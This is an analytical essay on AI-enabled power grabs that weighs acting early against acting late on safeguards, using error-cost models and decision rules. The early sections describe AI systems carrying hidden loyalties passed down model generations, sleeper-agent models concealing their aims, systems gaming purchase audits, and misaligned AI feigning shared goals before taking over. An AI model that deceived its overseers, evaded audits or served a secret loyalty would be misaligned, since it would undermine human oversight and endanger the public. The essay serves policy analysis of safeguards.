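# Acting Early or Late Against AI-Enabled Power Grabs: Error Costs and No-Regret Safeguards

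## What an AI-enabled power grab is and why the timing of safeguards is disputed

An AI-enabled power grab occurs when one person or a small group uses artificial intelligence to take control of a state, or to entrench control they already have, outside legal limits. It can be sudden, as in a coup, or gradual, as when a leader who won office lawfully uses AI to weaken the courts, the legislature, the press and the opposition until none of them works as a check. The gradual kind is often called democratic backsliding.

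Both are much older than AI, but AI could reduce the number of people a would-be ruler needs. Even dictators depend on soldiers to turn out, officials to carry out instructions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, in large part because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A ruler whose AI systems could do the work of all three groups would have far fewer people to persuade.

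Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They focus on AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. In April 2025 they described such systems as far beyond anything then available, but noted that many researchers and company leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. AI has advanced a lot in the twenty months since, so the caveat about available systems matters less now.

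### Three routes to power

A loyal AI workforce is the most visible of the three routes to a power grab that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A government could replace soldiers or officials with AI systems trained to put one leader's orders first. They don't expect this to happen by default, since lawmakers and the public would press for systems that obey the law, but they worry that this pressure could fail. A head of state often commands the armed forces already, so a demand that military robots obey the head of state sounds legitimate. A war scare cuts the time for review. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify. In one example, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out an illegal order. A plotter also wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because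 coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

Secret loyalties are harder to see. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group that someone has built into an AI system. In Forethought's example, the chief executive of an AI company replaces the research staff with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually the military buys a descendant. Testing the system at purchase may be too late, because by then it can try to pass the tests.

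Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. In 2025, however, the three researchers thought such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that slipping it into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. Their concern depends on two further developments. AI would have to take over most AI research, leaving few humans to notice, and auditors would have to end up with weaker tools than the company they audit, or with too little access to its models and training data. They concede that detection methods will also improve. Much of the case for this route depends on whether detection keeps pace with concealment, which is an open technical question.

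A few executives or officials with exclusive access to AI much stronger than everyone else's could seize power without relying on military robots. They could use the AI to develop weapons without employing workers who might blow the whistle, hack the military's autonomous systems, or find weak points in a constitution for a slower takeover. The danger comes from the gap in capabilities, since rival groups with the same capabilities could hold each other back. The Forethought researchers think such a gap could open between companies or within one. Between companies, rising training costs reduce the number of competitors, the first developer to automate its own research may gain a large lead, and a government might merge all development into one project. Within a company, managers limit the most dangerous models to fewer and fewer people, while AI replaces staff who used to need access.

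The routes can also reinforce one another. An executive with an openly obedient AI workforce can use it to plant secret loyalties in later systems, and exclusive access to the best models makes those loyalties hard for outsiders to find. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate the combination with a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project in 2030, replaces the human researchers with AI, hides a personal loyalty in every later system, and ends up with combat robots around the White House. The story explains the mechanism but is not evidence of how likely such a power grab is, which anyone deciding about safeguards would want to know.

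### Why an obedient AI does not remove the danger

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend for it. Solving alignment would not be enough, because the outcome also depends on whose aims the system pursues. As Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out, an AI that faithfully serves a person staging a coup is a catastrophe however well aligned it is.

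Misaligned AI could also enable a power grab. A system that only pretends to share the plotters' goals might still help them stage a coup, and they might hold power for a while before it took over. Misalignment makes a seizure less likely only when it is obvious, because few plotters would trust such a system.

The natural remedy is AI that refuses some orders. One proposal, law-following AI, would have developers train government systems to follow the law as well as instructions. But someone has to decide which laws count and how a system should judge whether an action breaks them, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. A system that errs towards refusal will turn down some lawful work, and commanders may not want machines with any discretion. According to Forethought, as of April 2025 designers built military AI only to follow instructions and left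 human operators to judge legality. That arrangement is sensible only while there are human operators, because they sometimes refuse or stall.

A gradual power grab does not require a robot army or an AI that surpasses human experts at everything. Large bureaucracies are slow, which limits what a leader can impose on a country, and AI could remove that limit. AI could also process surveillance data cheaply enough to let a government prosecute its political enemies on a scale that no staff of human investigators could manage.

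### How governments use frontier AI in late 2026

Two of the routes, loyal workforces and secret loyalties, depend on governments putting AI into their own institutions, which they are doing quickly. The best figures come from the US military, which opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025. By September 2026, about 1.7 million of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel had used it, and roughly half a million were using generative AI almost every day, according to officials quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). The comparable number at the start of the second Trump administration was around 80,000. The platform offers Google's Gemini and, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Officials plan to extend frontier models (the most capable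 general-purpose models) across the secret and top-secret networks.

Commercial models already run in classified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a shift to several vendors in those systems and in Maven, Palantir's battlefield data platform, after a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

However, GenAI.mil's half a million daily users are evidence of habitual use, and little evidence of how much authority anyone has handed over to AI. The platform began largely as a tool for back-office work. A senior official announced earlier in 2026 that staff had used it to create 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own. But another official told Vincent in September that agents were not available on government systems, and that work that took four hours there took 20 minutes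 at home with a commercial model. Both accounts may be true of different offices.

Weapons bear more directly on power grabs. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. Its organisers aim for initial operations by October 1, 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command requires authorization from Congress, but the organisers added that the defense secretary could delegate existing authorities if no legislation passes. The command's relevance to a power grab depends on how much the machines will do without human operators and whose orders they will accept. In the United States the rules on autonomous weapons rest on a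 Defense Department directive that a later leadership could rescind, and Forethought found no specific rules for general-purpose AI in the military.

Intelligence agencies are also adopting AI. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement, perhaps the first of its kind. Ellis expected AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and later, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), staff who run whole teams of agents. He insisted that the software would not do the analysts' thinking. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants AI to speed up searches that take its analysts days or weeks, according to *NSA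 wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models and that one of its senior officials wants access to every model.

Police use is more scattered. *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (News From The States, 2026) describes New Jersey detectives using AI to look for clues in an 11-year-old boy's decades-old disappearance, AI cameras following pedestrians and drivers through Trenton, and officers in several towns drafting incident reports with AI. In Britain, a police watchdog is investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot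 to make decisions* (TechSpot, 2026).

Police report-writing software offers an example of how secret loyalties could arise. Products such as Axon's Draft One turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a first draft of the report. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) argues for the American Civil Liberties Union that companies selling such software often sell other police technology too, and so have a motive to train the software to leave that technology out of reports or describe it favorably. This is an argument about incentives, and the stakes are far below those of a coup, but in both cases a public body would be relying on a system that secretly serves its maker.

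In nearly all of these cases, people still give and carry out the orders, and AI assists. Governments are some way from having an AI workforce that could replace the people who might refuse orders, but commercial models have already entered the institutions where such a workforce would matter.

### The dispute over timing

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about when to act. Some would wait because they think rules written before anyone understands the danger will be wrong and costly. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give a historical example in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. When steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to the greater danger of exploding boilers. Anyone drafting rules against AI-enabled power grabs today similarly has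 to rely on arguments to guess which route to a power grab matters most.

Delay also carries risks in a competitive world. CIA director John Ratcliffe holds that no approach to new technology is free of risk and that the agency has to move fast (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He was talking about AI adoption in general, but the same objection applies to safeguards that slow it. Forethought, which advocates safeguards, acknowledges in its policy list that some of its proposed rules may slow governments down, and that protecting a democracy is of little use if it then loses to a foreign rival.

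Those on the other side point out that nobody can correct a successful seizure afterwards. Once in control, a ruler could replace even close allies with loyal AI and might hold power indefinitely. If the ruler's country led the world in AI, the consequences would extend beyond its borders. Forethought's researchers conclude that safeguards have to be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, so preparation has to come earlier. They also expect careful rule-writing to be harder in a crisis, because governments rush systems into service during war or political turmoil.

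Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call the choice between these positions a false one. They argue that waiting is itself a decision, much like letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, but that legislators can pass a rule, learn from it and change it. That seems right for most regulation, but for power grabs the possibility of revision mostly favours acting early. Legislators can repeal a bad early rule, whereas after a seizure the people who would have written the missing rule may no longer hold office. This advantage depends on legislators actually revising rules, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser themselves observe that institutions prefer stability and that rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. Early safeguards may also fail because a leader set on seizing power might remove them first.

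One response to the dispute is to look for measures that impose so little burden, or are so useful in ordinary times, that their timing hardly matters. Three measures have drawn particular interest, though whether they qualify depends on the test used. Logging means keeping records of who used an AI system, for what, and with which instructions and results, so that others can review them. Multi-party authorization requires several people, ideally independent of one another, to approve an action before it goes ahead. Procurement transparency means disclosing which AI systems a government buys, from whom, for what use and on what terms.

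## Comparing the cost of acting too early with the cost of acting too late

Anyone deciding when to adopt safeguards against an AI-enabled power grab can make two mistakes. They can act too early and spend resources guarding against something nobody was going to attempt (a false positive), or act too late and have no protection when somebody does attempt it (a false negative). No policy rules out both, so the practical problem is how to trade one against the other. A small numerical model shows what the best trade-off depends on.

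### Two states of the world and three choices

Suppose that either nobody will try to seize power with AI, or somebody will try and will succeed unless safeguards stop them. A government that doesn't know which is true can wait, adopt a light package of cheap, partly effective safeguards, or adopt a heavy package that costs more and works better.

Let C be the cost of a package. The government pays it whether or not the threat is real, and it covers money, delay, lost benefits from AI and any harm the rules do. Let L be the loss from a successful power grab, and e the share of that loss that the package averts. (A 40% chance of preventing the seizure outright averts 40% of the loss on average, so e can stand for that too.)

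These numbers are invented for illustration and measured in multiples of the light package's cost. L is 1,000. The light package has C = 1 and e = 0.4, and the heavy one has C = 20 and e = 0.8. With no threat, the total loss is C. With a real threat, it is C + (1 − e)L, which gives 1 + 600 = 601 for the light package and 20 + 200 = 220 for the heavy one.

| Total loss | No threat | Threat is real |
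|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 |
| Light package | 1 | 601 |
| Heavy package | 20 | 220 |

Other fields often face this trade-off. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) describes a doctor choosing between watching a patient who may fall ill and treating the patient aggressively at once. Aggressive treatment prevents more illness but has side effects, so the choice depends on the size of the benefit relative to the harm.

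### How likely the threat has to be

Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Waiting costs pL on average. A package costs C for certain, plus p(1 − e)L on average for the part of the loss it fails to avert. The package is the better choice when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to C < peL, or

p > C / (eL)

This is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of the threat at which a safeguard is worth its cost. It is 1/400, or 0.25%, for the light package and 20/800, or 2.5%, for the heavy package.

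Those thresholds compare each package with doing nothing, but a government that could choose the light package should also compare the heavy one with it. The heavy package costs 19 more and averts a further 400 if the threat is real, so the extra cost is justified only when p exceeds 19/400, or 4.75%. In the model, waiting is therefore best when p is below 0.25%, the light package is best from there up to 4.75%, and the heavy package is best above that.

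| Average loss at a threat probability of | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Light package | 1.6 | 7 | 31 | 61 |
| Heavy package | 20.2 | 22 | 30 | 40 |

At 5%, the heavy package beats the light one by only one unit, far too small a margin to rely on. The light package would be better if the heavy one cost 22 instead of 20, or averted 75% of the loss instead of 80%. The case for doing something is much stronger, because at 5% the light package beats waiting unless it averts less than 2% of the loss.

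Nobody knows p, but a government only has to judge which side of each threshold it falls on. Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should go ahead even if they can't say where in that range the benefits fall. Sunstein distinguishes this "bounded" uncertainty from pure Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't attach any probabilities to them. One of his examples of a bounded case is a catastrophe with a probability between 1% and 5%. For a power grab in that range, the light package always beats waiting, and the heavy package beats the light one only at the very top of the range.

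Forecasters can estimate a range of probabilities by breaking the event into steps, judging each step against precedents, and multiplying the results. Matthew Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) defends this method for estimates of human extinction from AI. For a power grab, the steps might be that AI becomes capable enough, that someone with access to it tries, and that the existing checks fail. If those had probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%, the product would be 5%. However, if each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 40%. The light package is justified throughout that range, but the heavy one isn't justified in much of the lower end.

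Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on fragile assumptions. A flat "5%" would be an example if anyone treated it as a finding. The opposite mistake is to leave out whatever analysts can't quantify. Daniel Farber, a legal scholar, warns that ignoring or marginalising potential catastrophes because they can't be quantified could seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis. He gives runaway AI as an example of an event too unprecedented to have a reliable probability.

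### How much evidence it takes to change the choice

Evidence should move p. An audit might find a hidden loyalty in a military AI system, or look hard and find none. Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling real signals from noise, to work out how strong evidence has to be before a regulator acts on it. The measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the threat were real than if it weren't. The regulator should intervene when the likelihood ratio exceeds

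[P(no threat) / P(threat)] × [extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss]

For the heavy package, a false alarm (intervening when there is no threat) adds 20 to the loss, and a miss (failing to intervene when there is one) adds 1,000 − 220 = 780. At a starting estimate of 5%, the odds against the threat are 19 to 1, so intervening is justified if the likelihood ratio of the evidence is above 19 × 20/780, or about 0.49. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the threat, so the government should adopt the heavy package unless the evidence favours "no threat" by more than about 2 to 1. For the light package the threshold is 19 × 1/399, or about 0.048, so the government should adopt it unless the evidence favours "no threat" by more than 21 to 1.

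Suppose auditors find nothing nine times in ten when there is no plot, and catch six real plots in ten. A clean audit is then 2.25 times as likely without a plot as with one, which just meets the odds needed to drop the heavy package. To justify dropping the light package too, the auditors would have to catch about 96% of real plots. They are unlikely to do that when a capable AI system is trying to hide a secret loyalty, so a clean audit would rarely be a good reason to go without the light package.

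Kaivanto mainly asks whether a regulator should wait for evidence at all. In the model, evidence arrives as a score that tends to be higher when the danger is real. Scores form one bell curve when the danger is real and another, overlapping one when it isn't. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, measures how well current science can tell the two states apart. The regulator intervenes when the score is above a chosen cutoff. If a miss is vastly worse than a false alarm, the best cutoff is so low that practically any score would exceed it. Evidence can't change the decision, so there is no reason to wait for it, and Kaivanto calls this a red light for the technology. If a false alarm is vastly worse, the best cutoff is so high that practically no score would reach it, and the light is green. In the amber zone between them, the evidence could change the decision,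 so the regulator should wait and monitor.

In the running example, suppose the evidence is weak, with the curves one standard deviation apart. If there is no threat, the evidence would lead a government to reject the heavy package about 41% of the time, and the light package about once in 180 times. So the heavy package is in the amber zone, and the light one is so close to a red light that studying the matter first would rarely change the decision. With better evidence, and the curves two standard deviations apart, a government would reject even the light package 30% of the time if there were no threat, so waiting for the results would make more sense.

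Kaivanto's basic model covers a single date. It has no term for a seizure of power that happens while the regulator is still monitoring, and the value of keeping a choice open until more is known must be added as a separate cost.

If the evidence has no value, the amber zone disappears, and any small imbalance in expected costs leads straight to red or green. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. When people stop trusting risk science, each side relies on its own view of the costs, and one side wants to halt a technology while the other wants to remove every restriction. Evidence about AI-enabled power grabs has close to no value in this sense, because nobody has observed one. I expect disputes about them to remain disputes about priors and costs for some time.

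The costs in the formula also have to be estimated for a particular measure. Kaivanto argues that nobody can answer "is precaution warranted?" before answering "which precaution?", because each precaution has its own false-alarm and miss costs. One example is the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Some substitutes turned out to be toxic in animal tests, and many cost far more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The substitutes also add to global warming. These side effects occur whether or not the original fear was correct, so they belong in both entries for intervening. A combination of measures needs its own estimate too, since its cost may differ from the sum of the individual costs.

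This limits the model's use for AI. Kaivanto concludes that it can't handle general-purpose models as such, because their uses are too open-ended for anyone to list the costs of misjudging them. An analyst couldn't assign values to C and e for a proposal to "regulate frontier AI against coups", but could potentially do so for a rule that two officers must approve certain orders to a military AI system.

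### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have rules for people who would rather not assign a number to p. Under maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between how an option turns out and how the best option would have turned out in the same state of the world.

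If there is no threat, waiting is best, with a loss of 0, and the regrets are 0 for waiting, 1 for the light package and 20 for the heavy one. If the threat is real, the heavy package is best, with a loss of 220, and the regrets are 780 for waiting, 381 for the light package and 0 for the heavy one.

| | Average loss at 5% | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 1,000 | 780 |
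| Light package | 31 | 601 | 381 |
| Heavy package | 30 | 220 | 20 |

The heavy package does best in every column, but this agreement depends on its low price. With everything else fixed, someone who minimises the average loss at 5% would pay at most 21 for the heavy package before switching to the light one. Someone who follows minimax regret would pay up to about 200, and someone who follows maximin would pay up to 401. The maximin chooser would therefore spend 400 for certain to improve the worst case from 601 to 600, even if the threat had a one-in-a-million chance of being real.

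That is roughly why Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*, called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, while allowing that it is attractive under some conditions. The later essay sets out those conditions, drawing on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner. Gardiner gives the example of choosing between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, most people would choose the second. Maximin seems reasonable there because nobody can assign probabilities, the extra gain is trivial, and the bad outcome is intolerable. Sunstein thinks real policy rarely offers such a choice. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate large gains in money, health and safety. Regulators should therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they lose by avoiding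 it. They can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities.

Tokson is more favorable to maximin, and argues that AI is a prime example of a technology for which it is the right approach. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Tokson also requires the catastrophic risk to be more than trivial and accepts that regulation could be unjustified if its likely costs outweighed the harm. Both could support a heavy package that costs 20 against a loss of 1,000, but they would probably disagree if it cost 400.

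Minimax regret is less extreme because it counts the cost of needless action as a regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used minimax regret to choose among 100 candidate climate policies, scoring each in 100 possible states of the world and selecting the one with the smallest maximum regret. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that people sometimes confuse the rule with maximin, although the two are equivalent only in special cases, notably when the best achievable result is the same in every state.

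The rules also treat evidence differently. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) calls maximin "ultra-pessimistic" because, in typical choices between an old treatment and a new one, it leads to keeping the old one regardless of the data. In the power-grab example, maximin favours the new measure because waiting has the worst possible outcome. In both cases, someone who follows maximin strictly would not change their choice in response to evidence that leaves the worst case possible.

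Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others, a property the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to. Suppose the heavy package has a price of 250, so that its losses are 250 without a real threat and 450 with one. The largest regret is then 151 for the light package and 250 for the heavy one, so the light package wins. Now add a total moratorium that costs 300 and prevents any seizure. With a real threat, the lowest achievable loss falls to 300, which raises the light package's largest regret to 301. The heavy package's is still 250 and the moratorium's is 300, so the heavy package wins, even though the government rejects the option that was added. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that such a violation matters only if it makes people worse off, and that the rule can still lead them to an option that no other option beats in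 every state. Whoever draws up the list of options for lawmakers therefore has some influence over the result.

Whoever lists the possible states has even more influence over the result. Both rules give a power grab full weight once it appears in the table, however unlikely it is. Gardiner would admit only realistic threats, but Sunstein notes that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must already have some idea of its probability, so the choice of states still depends on probabilities. It seems more honest to calculate average loss for a rough range of values of p and use minimax regret as a check.

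### Which mistakes correct themselves

The strongest general argument for waiting comes from competition law. Frank Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) argued that courts should lean towards tolerating business practices they don't understand. The aim was to minimise the total cost of letting harmful practices escape, condemning or deterring beneficial ones, and running the system.

Easterbrook gave several reasons for leaning this way. Most cooperation between firms is beneficial, so a puzzling practice is probably harmless. A monopoly does damage only to the extent that it cuts output, while a ban on an efficient practice can raise the cost of every unit produced. The most important reason was that a mistaken ban becomes a precedent, so the benefits may be lost for good, whereas the high prices that follow a mistaken acquittal attract rivals, and the damage fades. "Monopoly is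 self-destructive", Easterbrook wrote, while conceding that the long run might be a long time coming. According to a later essay, *The Easterbrook Theorem*, the claim is that the prospect of new competitors limits the damage from missed harms, not that markets correct themselves perfectly.

Jonathan Baker's *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015) accepts the framework as neutral but disputes the premise that market power corrects itself quickly. Firms such as General Motors, IBM and Kodak stayed dominant for decades. A study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990 found that they lasted more than eight years on average, and they would probably have lasted longer if antitrust enforcement had not ended most of them. Dominant firms also undermine the competition that is supposed to erode their power. Microsoft shut out rival browsers that threatened its hold on operating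 systems, and an Ohio newspaper, the *Lorain Journal*, obstructed a competing radio station.

In the model, this argument is about the size of L. If a harm does 10 units of damage a year, L is 80 if something ends the harm after eight years and 1,000 if it lasts a century. Reducing L from 1,000 to 80 raises the light package's threshold from 0.25% to about 3%, and the heavy package's from 2.5% to about 31%. At a 5% threat, the light package would still be just worth having, but the heavy one would not. So Easterbrook's conclusion is right for the heavy package if the harm corrects itself.

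Easterbrook's case for restraint in antitrust assumes that wrongly allowing a harmful practice is easier to correct than wrongly banning a harmless one. That assumption fails for a power grab. A group that takes control of a state can replace the judges who would hear a case against it, which Microsoft could not do when it was sued for excluding a browser. Missing the danger would then be the lasting mistake, while legislators could repeal an unnecessary safeguard. By Easterbrook's own reasoning, the rule should therefore lean towards acting.

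Two parts of the original argument still have force. Easterbrook observed that prohibitions create constituencies of people who profit from them or have got used to them. A heavy package that costs 2 units a year costs 20 over ten years. If it lasts a century because nobody repeals it, it costs 200, and its threshold rises to 25%. The case for early action is also weaker for gradual backsliding than for a coup. While elections still matter, voters may remove the leader, and L is somewhere between the two extremes.

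Easterbrook's arithmetic also still holds. He supposed that 5% of some type of business arrangement is harmful and that courts get 10% of cases wrong. They would then condemn about 9.5 harmless arrangements for every 4.5 harmful ones. An alarm that flagged officials for plotting would likewise flag mostly innocent people. Two false alarms for each real catch may be tolerable when a miss does 39 times as much harm as a false alarm, as with the heavy package, but much of the harm from false alarms falls on the innocent people who come under suspicion. Rules that apply to everyone, such as requiring a second signature, avoid this problem because they place nobody under suspicion.

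### Whether a huge loss can justify anything

The threshold C/(eL) shrinks towards zero as the loss L grows. If the loss is set at a million because a ruler with an obedient AI workforce might never fall, the heavy package is worth adopting at a probability of one in 40,000. A critic can fairly object that this reasoning would let anyone with a frightening enough story justify any restriction. Easterbrook similarly complained that economists can prove that almost any useful practice might do harm under some conditions, and wrote that "We cannot live by existence theorems". Forethought's story of Dr. Nathan Reeves is an existence theorem of this sort.

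Part of the reply is to keep L finite. Kaivanto points out that treating a value as beyond any trade-off in effect assigns an infinite cost to losing it, which breaks the model. It also invites the other side to do the same. Some champions of innovation treat the loss of a new technology as equally intolerable, and a ratio of two infinite costs gives no guidance.

Sunstein adds that a society faces many hazards at once. If it pays heavily to eliminate each potential catastrophe, it may have nothing left for ordinary dangers that are far more likely. The threshold guards against this, but maximin doesn't. If there were a thousand separate hazards, each with a loss of 1,000 and a probability of 0.1%, buying a heavy package against every one would cost 20,000 and avert an average loss of 800. A government using the threshold would buy none of these packages, because each hazard's probability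 is below 2.5%.

Side effects give the critic an even better answer, because a large L magnifies them too. Suppose the heavy package has a 1% chance of causing a seizure, perhaps because it gives some office emergency powers over AI. That adds 10 to both of its entries, which become 30 and 230. Its threshold rises to 3.75%, and at a 5% threat the light package is now clearly better, at 31 against 40. As L becomes enormous, the money cost stops mattering and the test becomes whether the package prevents more seizures than it causes. If the threat probability is one in 10,000, a package that averts 80% of the loss fails that test if it has even a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the same disaster. Anyone who relies on tiny probabilities of a threat also has to count tiny probabilities of side effects, which hardly anyone can estimate that precisely.

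A simpler proposal is to ignore any risk whose probability is below a fixed cutoff. Kaivanto rejects a cutoff based on probability alone, because whether a risk is small enough to ignore also depends on the costs of the errors and on how well the evidence separates the two states.

The critic's complaint also applies less widely than it seems to. Rearranging the threshold gives the smallest loss that justifies a package, C/(ep). If the threat has a 5% probability, the light package is worth its cost when L is above 50, and the heavy one, compared with waiting, when L is above 500. Neither case depends on a near-infinite loss. At 1%, the light package is justified by a loss of only 250, but the heavy one requires 2,500, more than the example allows. A supporter of the heavy package at that probability would have to defend the larger loss or find a less costly package.

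## How large the two costs might be

Economists have measured the costs of some technology rules. But estimates of how likely an AI-enabled power grab is are people's judgments, and estimates of the damage it would do have to be based on earlier dictatorships.

### What technology rules have cost

The best-studied example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that developers launched half as many new ones in the following quarters. They also estimate that the benefit people get from apps falls by about a third in the long run. That estimate is less certain than the first two figures,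 which are based on counts, because it comes from a model of which apps people would have wanted. It also leaves out any gain in privacy.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared young technology firms in the EU with American ones and found that the European firms also raised less venture capital after the law took effect, through fewer and smaller deals. They looked only at the short run, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators behaved.

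The GDPR binds almost every business that handles Europeans' data, including a lone developer with a flashlight app. Rules about who may command a military AI system, or who may train the most capable models, would bind only some government departments and a handful of companies. The GDPR is therefore a warning about a heavy package of rules that spreads into ordinary uses of AI, but it is a poor guide to what a light package would cost.

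Most estimates of what AI rules cost are forecasts. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, and outside checks to add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. The forecast predates ChatGPT and leaves out the cost of products that companies would decide not to launch, which made up most of the GDPR's measured cost.

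For a government, the cost would probably be mainly delay. One Pentagon official complained that a job took four hours on government systems and 20 minutes at home. If each of the half a million people who use the department's AI platform almost daily had one such job a week, the lost time would equal the full working week of about 46,000 people. This rough estimate rests on one anecdote and a guess about how often such jobs arise, but it suggests that a safeguard that delays adoption across a whole department wastes far more time through the delay than through the forms it requires.

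The worry about rival states has already changed policy. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the White House planned in 2026 to set a 90-day window for testing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, but the president dropped the plan after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China. The executive order that followed allowed 30 days. At the end of June 2026, the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* that new limits on model releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

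The size of that loss depends on how long the American lead is. Two extra months of review would hardly matter against a lead of two years, but would use up most of a lead of three months.

### How likely a coup is, by published estimates

Tom Davidson, the first author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, gave the most specific figure. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he put the risk for the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up".

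In reaching his 10% estimate, Davidson thought it fairly likely that very few companies would build superintelligent AI, that their chief executives would face few effective checks, and that they would want somewhat more power. He thought it less likely that an executive would plant a secret loyalty before the world had put up defences, or that the plan would then work technically. He gave these two steps 40% each, which makes 16%, and treated that as roughly the same as 10%. He added that the total should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the head of government. Two routes at 16% each would make about 30%, so his reasoning supports almost any figure between 10% and 30%.

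In another interview from July 2025, rebroadcast in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson put a time frame on the estimate, guessing about 10% for the United States over the next 30 years, compared with around 2% from existing political trends without AI. Asked about the next five years, he gave no number. He doesn't expect the risk to be spread evenly, which would make it about 1.7% over five years. He thinks the danger will probably appear and resolve itself within about four years, with no election in between.

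His 10% already allows for the chance that the world recognizes the danger and adds safeguards, so the matching p in the running example would be higher. On the other hand, only a few dozen people work on this risk, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. People who think a danger is tiny rarely choose to work on it, so estimates from this group may be too high.

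Most other published numbers measure something broader. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post, gives a 30% chance of a permanent loss of human potential in futures where AI doesn't wipe people out, but that figure combines a regime with abhorrent values, nuclear war, an engineered disease and partly misaligned AI. The blogger finds a coup from within government scarier than a company coup, and is sceptical of the latter because the chief executive would need members of the alignment team and the security staff to join the conspiracy. The blogger compares this to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors.

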